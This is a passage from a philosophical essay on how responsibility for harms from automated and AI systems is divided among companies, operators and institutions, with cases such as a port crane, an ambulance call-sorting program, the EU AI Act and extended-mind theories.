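Her two colleagues who voted against the proposal did refuse. But if one of them later enters the higher speed into the crane's settings, he becomes an enactor of a decision he opposed, and Pettit's argument about Ana applies to him.

The woman who wrote the camera program intended it for a furniture warehouse, where nobody wears a wet raincoat. She published it, and the port copied it without telling her, so by the evening of the accident there was nothing she could still refuse to do. Her responsibility depends on what she did when she published the program. If she warned that she had tested it only indoors, the port's engineers had to find out whether it worked in the rain, but if she advertised it as suitable for any site, she contributed to their mistake.

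She is also not a designer in Pettit's sense. The designer is whoever decided that a camera, an alarm and two seconds were enough to protect the dockers. De Haan holds that if people design a group so that it cannot respond to moral reasons, we can hold them responsible for what it does. This is plausible for the founders of a company but not for someone whose work others have built into a system she has never heard of.

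### When everyone has an excuse

Pettit accepts that members can have excuses, and he mentions three. They may not know about the harm, through no fault of their own. They may reasonably think that nothing they do will make a difference. Or they may be under pressure from others, as the operator would be if the port dismissed people for stopping the crane without good cause. Even if each member is only partly excused, the blame they deserve individually may add up to much less than seems right for the harm. Pettit calls this a deficit in the accounts, and thinks that the group's own responsibility can make it up.

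His main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. According to List, the official inquiry found very poor safety standards throughout the operating company, yet no one's legal responsibility seemed to match the scale of the disaster.

Sometimes no group can bear the responsibility that individuals lack. In List's example of a freak stampede in a town centre, people are injured although the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved well, and the pedestrians are not a group agent. The ferry company is different only if it independently meets the conditions for responsibility. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) object that Pettit is too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in the first place.

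Pettit also makes a forward-looking argument that if only individuals could be responsible, people would have an incentive to organize themselves so that they all profited from a harm and each had an excuse for it. The port's owners could buy software from a stranger, divide the decision about speed among seven people and hire operators who were too new to object. If others hold the port itself responsible, this arrangement no longer protects it. This is a good reason to hold groups responsible, but the practice deters such arrangements only if the penalties reach the people who would make them. A fine that falls on shareholders may not affect the managers.

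Some people worry that blaming groups shields individuals. A company might gladly pay a fine if that ends the investigation. In principle this should not happen, because Ana is just as much to blame whether or not we also blame the company. Pettit's argument therefore gives us no reason to let a case against a company replace the cases against its members. But investigators have limited time, and a prosecutor who has already won a case against the company has less reason to spend years finding out which managers knew what.

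### Moral crumple zones

Blame can also fall too heavily on an individual. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares some operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it. This can happen by accident or on purpose.

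One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The angle of its wings soon became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. The French investigators listed several causes, including training and the feedback the pilots received, but American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

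Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify an autopilot. The autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Research on human performance shows that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency, and that their skills fade when a machine does most of the work. But if the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. The port could use its two seconds in the same way, and the stop button would then give it someone to blame while doing little for the dockers.

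At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they turned off pumps that were cooling it. No instrument showed them the water level directly, and the instrument they relied on was misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a pipe. A presidential commission recognized these wider problems, but said early in its report that human failures had turned a minor incident into a major accident.

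Elish does not claim that the operators were faultless, and a few famous accidents are not enough to establish how often blame goes to the wrong person. The operator does not always get the blame. When the Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that investigators had been working for months before the public heard of the overdoses. The technicians also had almost no way of knowing that anything was wrong. Elish expects crumple zones mainly right after a widely reported accident, and sees one forming around the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

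Pettit's argument about enactors has to be applied carefully in such cases. The operator was the one who failed to press the button, just as Ana was the one who turned the wheel. But this matters for blame only if the operator could have acted otherwise in more than a formal sense.

### Mathematical models of voids

Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap from new AI systems reduces to collective agency and the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people each contribute a little. If so, results about committees should also be useful for cranes and aircraft.

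Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, count a competent person as responsible for some feature of an outcome if she contributed to it and had an alternative that was less likely to contribute. A "void" is an outcome with a feature for which nobody is responsible. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Two places are equally likely, and each friend goes to a different one. Neither had a better option, so neither is responsible for their failure to meet.

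Responsibility is "fragmented" if people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Suppose a hiring committee's votes are tied among Ben, Alice and Charlie. Ben and Alice work on the theory of voting, and Charlie works on statistics. The chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. A member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department's hiring a voting theorist, and a member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for its hiring a man, but neither is responsible for both.

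Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if it has a dictator, someone who can force any outcome whatever the others do. They prefer fragmentation to dictators or voids. The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it covers features of outcomes that nobody cares about and does not show that voids are common. At the port, some fragmentation seems right. The committee should answer for the speed of the crane, and the engineers for using a warehouse program outdoors.

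Braham and van Hees also reject Pettit's claim that nobody is responsible when a company adopts a pay sacrifice that all its workers oppose. Any worker could have prevented it by voting insincerely, so there is a responsibility void only if voting that way would be wrong. This reply is weaker for the driverless ferry, because a false safety report is much harder to defend than a tactical vote. Each inspector did have an honest alternative, since the ferry waits for all three sets of findings and she could have withheld hers. But if each inspector was justifiably certain that the others would confirm the fault she had found, Braham and van Hees would call the result an "epistemic" void. They think such voids are unlikely in committees, but a tablet that hides everyone else's findings makes them easier to create.

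Two papers from 2025 use a stricter test, under which someone is responsible for a harm only if she could have prevented it, whatever the others did. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) applies this test to an innocent prisoner on death row. In many American states, the prisoner lives only if a clemency board supports the petition and the governor then grants it.

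| Board | Governor | Prisoner | Who could have guaranteed that the prisoner lived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | Grants | Lives | (no harm) |
| Supports | Refuses | Dies | The governor |
| Refuses | Cannot overrule the board | Dies | Nobody |

In the last row, the board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's life, because the governor might have refused. The governor could not have saved the prisoner either, because the board had already said no. Nobody is responsible, even though each knew what the other could do and they acted in a fixed order.

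Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, offer a way to fill such gaps. Someone has second-order responsibility if she could have guaranteed that no gap would arise. The board could have done this by supporting the petition, since the governor would then have been responsible for any execution. If a gap remains at the second order, we can ask who is responsible for that one, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* people each act once, in a fixed order and knowing what the others have already done, someone is always responsible at order *n* or lower.

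It is odd, though, to say that a board which turned down an innocent prisoner's petition is responsible only for the fact that no one is responsible for his death. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge another sense of responsibility, in which the board is responsible for the death because its refusal guaranteed it. On Braham and van Hees's test, the board is also directly responsible, since it could have avoided contributing to the death by supporting the petition. The gap in responsibility comes from requiring that one person be able to guarantee a good outcome, which few people in a large system can do.

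Second-order responsibility makes more sense for managers. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, nobody reviews a conference paper. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned it to nobody, the chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is at fault. A port manager who leaves the control room empty is in the same position.

The choice of a stop mechanism also affects who is responsible on the strict test. If either of two operators can stop the crane and neither does, both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this "diffusion" and warn that each may leave the job to the other. If stopping the crane requires both operators and neither acts, there is a gap, meaning that nobody is responsible. Engineers can sometimes avoid both problems by changing the order in which people act. However, Jiang and Naumov prove that checking a system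 for gaps is, in general, at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

### More responsibility than we can use

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that the problem with AI is too much responsibility. The responsibility Kiener has in mind is "strict moral answerability", which a person has for a harm if she helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong. In an example from Bernard Williams, a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver owes the parents an account of what happened, an assurance that he took care and an acknowledgment of his part in it.

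Kiener applies this to a self-driving car. Carol wrote software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day, the extra speed and the poor grip together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and so are any testers, regulators and consultants who contributed. Adding more people makes no one less answerable. But someone who was only a backup, like Ben at the well, is not answerable for what happened, because he did not help to cause it.

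This is compatible with Pettit's shortfall, since many people at the port may owe the docker's family an explanation even if none of them deserves much blame. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for harm in this way, it is unclear why we would also need blame, unless their answers reveal that someone was at fault. But Pettit's worry about incentives remains. Owners who had arranged for everyone to have an excuse could explain themselves, apologize and still run the crane at the same speed.

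Kiener worries that we cannot question everyone who is answerable, and that it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick only some of them. One solution is for a suitable person to volunteer, which gives others permission to hold her answerable. Even if nobody volunteers, the choice need not be arbitrary, because Kiener also allows that people who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer and that we may approach them first. The family could reasonably begin with the committee that set the speed, but it would be arbitrary to begin with the operator just because she was nearest to the button.

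## Harm from many contributors who form no group agent

The docker's family could turn to the port, a single organization whose committee had set the crane's speed. An AI product may have no such organization behind it. One company supplies data, another trains a general model, a third adapts the model to a task, and a fourth deploys it. They have separate owners and aims, deal with each other through contracts, and have no procedure for deciding anything together. By Pettit's standards they are not a group agent, so his argument for blaming a group in its own right does not cover them.

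Suppose an ambulance service uses a program to sort emergency calls. Five parties shape what happens to a caller.

| Contributor | What it noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier, which sells transcripts of calls to a health helpline | Transcripts of slurred speech are full of errors | Deleted those calls |
| Model developer | Its model guesses wildly about garbled text | Trained the model to label such text "unclear" |
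| Sorting company, which adapts the model for ambulance services | All 100 "unclear" calls in its test were accidents or pranks | Put "unclear" calls in a queue and told customers to ring back within two minutes |
| Ambulance service | It is short of staff on Saturday nights | Told its handlers to answer urgent calls first |
| Call handler | The queue is long | Rang people back in order |

One Saturday, a man having a stroke calls for help. His speech is slurred, so the program labels the call "unclear". The handler rings back half an hour later, too late to save him.

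Each contributor had a sensible reason for what it did, but nobody recognized that the danger to people having strokes was a reason to answer slurred calls quickly. The contributors resemble the three people reading gauges at the reactor, except that they have no interlock to combine what they know. Neither the members nor the system responds to the danger from strokes.

The chain can also fail after everyone has seen the danger. Suppose the handler reports the death and the ambulance service complains to the sorting company. The company cannot put all unclear calls first, because accidental calls would then delay the urgent ones. It asks the developer to train the model to recognize slurred speech. The developer agrees and asks the supplier for the missing calls, but the supplier no longer has them. All five have responded to the danger, but the program still sorts calls as before. This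 is member-only responsiveness, and the five form no organization that could be at fault for it.

### Hard to find, or not there at all

Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The problem is that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's policies that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson rejected the shortcuts of blaming whoever is at the top or the whole group. He wanted to know what each official had done and with what excuse.

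Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Teams write software in separate modules and reuse old code, so the decision that led to a failure may be far removed from it. She also criticized software companies for claiming ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them.

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) regard AI as an especially severe case of the problem of many hands. They distinguish causing an outcome from having duties in a role, being legally liable and being morally responsible. Their test for causation is much like the one List applies to votes. The data supplier helped to cause the man's death according to this test, but it does not follow that the supplier had a duty to prevent it or deserves blame for it.

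Porter and colleagues also give criteria for assigning duties to a role. For example, a duty should be achievable with the support available, and it should not conflict with the person's other duties. The call handler's duties meet neither criterion, since on a busy night she cannot both answer every urgent call first and ring everyone else back within two minutes.

None of this shows whether anyone is to blame for the man's death. Suppose an engineer at the sorting company had warned that stroke patients would end up in the queue, and her manager had dismissed the warning. The manager would then be to blame, but the evidence would be in company email that the man's family cannot read. Better records and a right to inspect them would solve that problem. But if all five contributors had taken reasonable care, an investigator who read every email would still find nobody to blame.

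Sometimes people have all the facts and still disagree about how much care was reasonable. Suppose one in 2,000 unclear calls comes from someone having a stroke. A test of 100 unclear calls would then have about a 5 per cent chance of including a call from a stroke patient. Better records would not settle whether the sorting company should have tested more calls or asked a doctor what slurred speech can mean, because that is a moral question.

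András Szigeti argues that there is no deficit of responsibility when nobody is to blame for a harm. Either individuals did something culpable and we can hold them responsible, or nobody did and there is no one to blame, though the victims may still deserve redress. Szigeti is replying to Pettit, who thinks a company's own responsibility can make up any deficit its members leave. Pettit's answer doesn't apply to the ambulance program, because its contributors form no group agent, so anyone who thinks there is a deficit in that case has to find another way to fill it.

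### Strangers who fail to act together

Virginia Held argued in 1970 that a random collection of individuals can sometimes be morally responsible. In one of her cases, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, three pedestrians find a man trapped in a collapsed building with a bleeding leg. They cannot decide what to do first or how to organize themselves, so they do nothing. Held concludes that they are responsible for failing to organize themselves so that they could decide. She allows that people may be responsible for this even if none of them is responsible for failing to do what an organized group should have done.

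The encyclopedia entry describes the verdict as puzzling. The pedestrians are just three individuals, so any blame divides among them and none is left for the group. The injured man needed one sensible person to take the lead.

Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, raises a different difficulty for Held's view that every member of a responsible collection is responsible, though perhaps in different proportions. A bully is beating someone up in a subway car. He is too strong for any one passenger to stop, but two could do it. One passenger calls the police and begs the others to help her, but they look away, and the victim suffers further injuries before the police arrive. The passengers failed to act as a group, but the passenger who sought help did nothing wrong, even though she was a member of that group. Held's view therefore seems false.

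Schmid still thinks the passengers can be jointly responsible, provided they are jointly aware that the failure is theirs. Joint awareness takes more than each passenger privately noticing the attack and guessing that the others have too. In that case, the passengers who refused to help are personally responsible for the group's failure, but the one who asked them is not.

Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, also looks for something that connects the people we blame. If two people could have lifted a girder off a dying man, any two people who failed to lift it were equally involved causally, including people who had never heard of him. Petersson therefore counts people as a collective agent only if they see themselves as parts of one unit of activity and seeing themselves this way helps explain what they do. Petersson also cites Stanley Bates's observation that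 the people in Held's examples discuss what to do and have at least an informal way of deciding.

The contributors to the ambulance program are less connected to one another than the passengers are. The data supplier does not know that the program exists. Held accepts that a person who rings a doorbell is not responsible for an explosion if, unknown to her, someone has wired the bell to a bomb, and the supplier is in much the same position. The ambulance service and the sorting company, however, agreed how the queue would work and knew that each was relying on the other. If both also knew that the two-minute limit was failing and let it go on, Schmid and Petersson could reasonably count this as a joint failure. Only these two of the five contributors would then be responsible together.

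### Who could have called a meeting?

Even if the five contributors were not a group agent, one of them may have had a duty to turn them into one. Collins argues in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* that when morality calls for something only a collective could do, and no collective exists, individuals can have duties to take steps towards forming one. Once the collective exists, it has the duty to act, so no one is required to do alone what only a group can do.

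Collins's later book, *Group Duties*, adds a duty for people who are not yet an organized group. According to its review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, they should respond to each other with the aim of producing the outcome or forming a collective, unless another group is better placed to help. Hindriks (2022) similarly holds that a person facing a problem of many hands may have to help solve it or get others to help.

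Collins's duty can fall on bystanders who had nothing to do with the danger. Kahn focuses on people whose separate, uncoordinated acts together cause harm, and argues that they must organize to prevent the harm they would otherwise keep helping to cause. Kahn's account fits the ambulance program better, because the program's contributors are more like drivers whose cars together pollute a town than like passengers who happen to witness a crime.

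A duty to organize still has to fall on someone specific, and organizing is much harder for some parties in the chain than for others. Suppose the developer has 5,000 business customers and the sorting company serves 40 ambulance services. One of the developer's employees would need about three years to talk with every customer for an hour. The sorting company could talk with all its customers and the developer for an hour each in 41 hours. The handler could talk to her colleagues over lunch, but she cannot reach handlers in other cities.

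The sorting company would also learn the most. If each service gets 500 unclear calls a week, it gets one from a stroke patient about every four weeks, among 2,000 other calls, and its staff could easily take each death for bad luck. All 40 services together get about ten calls from stroke patients a week, so the sorting company could collect as many cases in one week as a single service would see in 40 weeks.

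It had told its customers to ring back within two minutes, so even without suspecting strokes it had reason to ask whether they were managing to, and what had happened to the people who waited. A quarterly meeting with the ambulance services would have been an easy way to find out. If the meeting had adopted a procedure for changing the queue and kept its decisions consistent, it might have become a group agent of the kind Pettit describes.

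The others might have refused to come. Hospitals may be unwilling to share patients' records, and a rival may offer the ambulance services a cheaper program with no meetings. The sorting company would then resemble the passenger who asked for help, and we could not blame it for failing to organize the others. But unlike her, it was helping to cause the harm, so it would still have to do what it could alone, such as hiring staff to ring people back or refusing to sell the program to services that kept callers waiting.

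Failing in a duty to organize also doesn't automatically make a contributor to blame for the harm that follows. If the sorting company never called a meeting, we can blame it for that. To blame it for the man's death, we would have to show that a meeting would probably have revealed the danger in time and that the company should have expected a meeting to reveal dangers of that kind.

### Blaming a loose grouping so that it will organize

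Pettit argues that blaming a company may make it fit for responsibility. In *Responsibility Incorporated* he makes the more radical proposal that this developmental reason for blame extends to groupings that are only "embryonic" agents. His example is a nation whose government has done wrong. If we blame only the government, we miss an opportunity to give the people an incentive to challenge it and to change the constitution under which it acts.

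On this reasoning, a regulator could hold all the contributors to the ambulance program responsible for the man's death, in the hope that they would start working together. The obvious objection is that this is unfair. If each company had to pay a million euros, the data supplier would pay as much as the sorting company, although the supplier did not know what others would do with its transcripts and had no say in how the queue worked. A company that had repeatedly warned the others would pay too.

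Pettit defends blaming people as members on the ground that membership gives them some influence, however small, over what the group does. Enactors also answer separately for their own part. This defence is fair for an association whose members can object or vote, but the data supplier cannot object to a decision about a queue it has never heard of.

Tinnevelt (2009), in *Collective Responsibility, National Peoples, and the International Order*, doubts that the method would work in such cases. Holding a three-year-old responsible for wetting his pants may help train him, but holding him responsible for being unable to read is senseless. In the same way, blame cannot teach a people to restrain a totalitarian government if they have little or no power over it. Tinnevelt concludes that Pettit needs a threshold above which it makes sense to treat a grouping as responsible. Pettit also has to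 explain who counts as a member and whether members can escape blame by voicing opposition or only by leaving.

The ambulance program's contributors probably fall below any such threshold. Unlike a nation, which has a government, the five contributors have nobody who acts in the name of them all. The limits of their membership are also unclear, since the developer belongs to a different chain for each of its customers. Pettit's proposal is more plausible for the sorting company and its 40 customers, who know each other and could form a committee within weeks.

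A regulator could still require all the companies to pay, on the grounds that this would make products safer. Petersson discusses a similar proposal by Torbjörn Tännsjö, who compares collective responsibility to strict liability. Petersson replies that strict liability sets aside questions of guilt to prevent harm and compensate for it, so making the data supplier pay would not show that it deserved blame.

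### Joint responsibility without a group agent

Miller (2025), writing about autonomous weapons, offers an account of joint responsibility that needs no group agent, actual or embryonic. On this account, people act jointly when they share an end that each has only because the others have it, and each intentionally does her part in the true belief that together they will achieve it. Each is then individually responsible for her own action and, jointly with the others, for the outcome.

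Miller gives the example of a drone strike in which a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts confirm it from video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. They are jointly responsible for killing him, although none of them did it alone and Miller does not treat the crew as a further agent that could bear the responsibility instead. Being responsible in this sense does not always mean being to blame, since the crew may deserve praise if the man really was a terrorist about to kill innocent people.

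This avoids unfairly blaming people simply as members, since each person is responsible because of something she did or failed to do. It also explains why the passenger who asked for help is innocent, because she did not join the others in doing nothing.

How far joint responsibility extends along a supply chain depends on who shares a goal. The sorting company's engineers, the ambulance service's managers and the handler all want ambulances to reach the people who need them, and each depends on the others to achieve this, so it is plausible that they are jointly responsible for how the program sorts calls. The data supplier wants to sell transcripts, and would want to even if nobody sorted emergency calls. The developer depends on the supplier but not the other way round, and for Miller an action is joint only if the dependence is mutual.

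Miller sometimes spreads responsibility more widely than this, holding that if commanders deploy a weapon they know is unpredictable, designers, manufacturers and operators who also knew this share responsibility for the bad results. By the same reasoning, a developer that sold its model for emergency calls, knowing that it misread slurred speech, would share responsibility for the man's death. That seems right, but the reason is that the developer knowingly took an unjustified risk with other people's lives, which would be wrong whether or not it shared an end with anyone.

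Miller's account is therefore most useful for the part of the chain where people work together. Further up, we have to ask what each company knew and how much care it took, as Thompson did about officials. If everyone took reasonable care, the account does not identify anyone to blame. But Miller adds that institutions can create new responsibilities. If someone designs a role that includes finding out what happens to callers in the queue, the person who takes the job can be at fault for not finding out.

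### What the EU's AI Act requires

Legislators can create such roles too. The EU's AI Act treats programs that classify emergency calls as "high-risk" and gives different duties to different companies. It places the heaviest duties on the "provider", the company that develops a high-risk system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. In this case, the provider is the sorting company.

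| Contributor | Main duties under the Act | Date from which they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, publish a summary of its training data | 2 August 2025 |
| Sorting company | Manage risks, use representative data, check that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, monitor it afterwards, report serious incidents | 2 December 2027 |
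| Ambulance service | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents to the sorting company and the authorities | 2 December 2027 |

The duties for high-risk systems were to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The ambulance service will also have to assign trained people to oversee the program, and it will have to suspend the program's use if it has reason to think the program is dangerous.

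A company can become a provider without building a system from scratch. If the ambulance service had taken a general-purpose AI system and set it to sort emergency calls, the service would have had the provider's duties. A company also takes on these duties if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system or substantially modifies it. The original provider must then cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

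The Act therefore assigns most of the work to the contributor that could most easily organize the others. The sorting company would have to test its program on data that represent the people who call ambulances, including those who slur their words. It would receive reports of deaths from all 40 services, so it could notice a pattern that no single service could see.

The Act does less to move warnings further up the chain. It has no separate duties for companies that only sell data, so the supplier could go on deleting slurred calls. The developer must tell the sorting company about the model's limits, and the two must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the sorting company needs to comply. But the Act does not expressly require the developer to retrain its model whenever a customer finds a fault. The sorting company could ask for a promise to do so in the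 contract, but a developer with 5,000 customers can refuse because losing one would matter little to it.

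## Extended agency and distributed cognition as alternatives

Some theories treat people and machines as a unit even where they form no group agent, as with the ambulance program. On one view, a tool can become part of a person's mind. On another, several people and their instruments can carry out a task as a single computation. On a third, a person and her tools can be morally responsible together. Evidence about how people think with tools could support the first two views without supporting the third.

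### Otto's notebook

In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, whereas imagining the turn takes about a second. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that turning the shape on the screen is part of the players' thinking. If a chip in the brain turned the shape, we would call the process cognitive, and it should not matter that the screen is outside the skull.

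Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, so he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls the address and walks there too. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed this before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have had a false belief and walked to the wrong place.

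Otto is still the only one who acts, and the notebook has no beliefs of its own. Not every tool counts as part of a person's mind. According to Heersmink's summary of the conditions in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality* (2016), Otto must be able to rely on the information, trust it and get at it easily, and he must have endorsed it at some point. Heersmink prefers to treat integration as a matter of degree, so a map on a phone that its owner has adapted to her habits is closer to being part of her mind than a street sign is.

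Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Clark and Chalmers when they extend guidance control to machines. They may not need to, since a weapon can be part of a mechanism in Fischer's broad sense without being part of anyone's mind. Clark and Chalmers's example of Otto is also an awkward comparison, because his notebook serves only him. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, a collision avoidance system swerves an aircraft out of another's path. The pilot normally defers to the system in a split-second emergency, but may override it if, for instance, the other pilot is obviously overriding his own system. When she defers, the aircraft follows priorities that its designers chose. We can say that the designers' reasons still guide the aircraft, but since they may never have entered the cockpit, it would be strange to say that their minds extend into it.

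### Where a cockpit keeps its memory

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who has observed crews on more than a hundred airline flights, studies the cockpit as a whole. An airliner's wings give too little lift at low speeds, so the crew must extend panels called slats and flaps as the aircraft slows to land. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes how crews handle these speeds in the McDonnell Douglas MD-80. At 122,000 pounds, the minimum is 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted and 177 knots with only the slats extended. The landing speed with the flaps fully extended is 128 knots.

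The crew prepare for landing about half an hour beforehand, when they are not too busy. The pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a display, opens a booklet to the page listing the speeds for that weight, and puts it where both pilots can see it. He reads the speeds aloud, and each pilot slides small markers, called speed bugs, to the right places on the edge of an airspeed dial. Later, as the needle approaches a marker, the flying pilot calls for the next flap setting and her colleague moves the handle. Neither has to recall a number. Hutchins concludes that the cockpit remembers the speeds, largely through the booklet, the markers and the way the pilots use them, and that the markers do not improve the pilots' own memories.

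Error correction is also spread across the cockpit. Suppose the flying pilot swaps two digits and sets a marker at 125 knots instead of 152. Before landing, both pilots must compare the markers on the two dials with each other and with the page, so they should find the mistake. If her colleague had opened the booklet at the wrong page, the dials and the page would all match. But each page also shows the weight it is for, which the pilots can compare with the aircraft's actual weight on the display a few inches above. If that display were wrong, none of these comparisons would help, and a pilot would have to notice that the speeds were unusual for such a flight.

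Some useful features of the system were unplanned. The pilot who is not flying must speak up if the speed on the final approach is more than five knots off target. The marker for the target speed is about ten knots wide at its base, so he only needs to see whether the needle points to any part of it. Engineers chose the width to make the marker easy to find without hiding too much of the scale, and did not foresee that pilots would use it to judge how far the speed was off target.

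A later paper, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, argues that this approach improves on studying individual pilots but still falls short of describing the cockpit as a joint system. Even if Hutchins is right about memory, the cockpit is not a case of system-only responsiveness. Both pilots know that flying too slowly is dangerous, which is why they set the markers, whereas nobody at the reactor knew of any danger. Hutchins's account also explains how a crew avoids mistakes, but not whom to blame for one.

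### A murderer and his car

Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, argues that responsibility for an act lies with whoever or whatever carried it out. In one example, two men plan a murder. One provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, and the other runs the victim down with a car. Hanson holds that the two men and the car are responsible together, because the men could not have run anyone down without the car. Hanson agrees that responsibility requires awareness and free choice, which only the men have, and doesn't claim that the car is responsible by itself. But nobody can be responsible for running someone down unless it happens, and the men and the car did it together. By the same argument, when two people use a rope to rescue a toddler from a well, the people and the rope as a whole are responsible for the rescue.

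A year earlier, Hanson (2008), in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, had treated moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. Giere (2008), in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, replied that an object is not morally responsible for an outcome just because the outcome could not have happened without it. Hanson's later paper avoids part of this objection by holding only the whole responsible. But being necessary for the deed is a poor reason for counting something as part of the whole. Hanson leaves out things that hardly matter, such as the make of the car, and things that are always there, such as gravity. Neither exclusion covers the victim, without whom the murder could not have happened, yet nobody thinks the victim is one of the responsible parties.

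Hanson also argues from degrees of responsibility. A woman has some responsibility when she rides a bicycle, more when she drives a car and far more if, as President of the United States, she can order a nuclear attack. She is the same person in each case, and we always expect her to be careful, so Hanson concludes that three different combinations of woman and machine must be responsible. But a person's responsibility can grow without anything else sharing it. A lifeguard has more responsibility when watching forty swimmers than when watching two, though the swimmers are not part of the agent who is responsible.

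The argument that matters most for automated systems concerns Eurotransplant, which uses computers to rank patients waiting for organs. Hanson says that if such a system learned from experience, it would eventually be impossible to separate what the people did from what the computers did, and we could hold only the whole responsible. This looks like Veluwenkamp's epistemic problem of finding out who is responsible. Hanson replies that we also hold a person responsible as a whole, without separating the effects of genes from those of childhood. But a person can consider our criticism and change her ways without knowing which of her genes are to blame. Eurotransplant can do this only through its staff and their procedures. If Eurotransplant is fit for blame as a whole, that is because it is an organization of the kind Pettit describes, which it could be without any computers.

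### Who is in charge of the whole?

*Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy* (Cash 2010) goes further than Hanson in moving away from individuals. If thinking extends beyond a person, the beliefs and desires that are her reasons for acting might belong to a larger entity that she is only part of. Cash connects this with feminist criticism of the idea that autonomous people are self-sufficient, and concludes that individual responsibility is a special case that derives from something communal. The criticism is persuasive about where people get their abilities, but it does not follow that the community is responsible for how they use them. A surgeon depends on her teachers and nurses, but she is still individually responsible if she leaves in the middle of an operation to play golf.

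Institutions, however, sometimes seem to be the better candidates. Levy (2018), in *Socializing Responsibility*, suggests looking for whatever in a situation responds to reasons and counting that as the agent, rather than asking, as philosophers usually do, whether a particular person responds to reasons. Levy adapts a thought experiment in which neuroscientists manipulate a man called Plum into killing a Ms White. In Levy's version, each neuroscientist responds to only a small part of the information, so none of them grasps what they are bringing about, but together they are as responsive to reasons as guidance control requires. Levy thinks the group itself could then be blamed, and that others might hold it to account by breaking it up.

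This would be a much richer kind of system-only responsiveness than the reactor's, since an interlock reacts to a single danger. It is harder to say whether Plum and the scientists would together *recognize* reasons. Levy compares them to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle concludes that following rules is not understanding. His critics reply that the room as a whole understands Chinese, and anyone who rejects their reply can reject Levy's composite agent too. Levy also sets aside Fischer's ownership condition. Plum and the scientists would probably fail it, because none of them is in a position to see the group as open to blame.

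Levy (who doubts that anyone is ever morally responsible but sets this aside for the sake of argument) accepts that few real composites may have such rich abilities. Many institutions are too loosely organized to be agents, but Levy insists that their members are not therefore blameworthy by default. Until the mid-1980s, for example, doctors did not treat stomach ulcers with antibiotics, because nobody had shown that bacteria cause them. Like a single ambulance service, a single doctor saw too few patients to discover the pattern. Those doctors harmed people by relying on the medical knowledge of their time, but they were not to blame, whether or not the medical profession was an agent that could be blamed.

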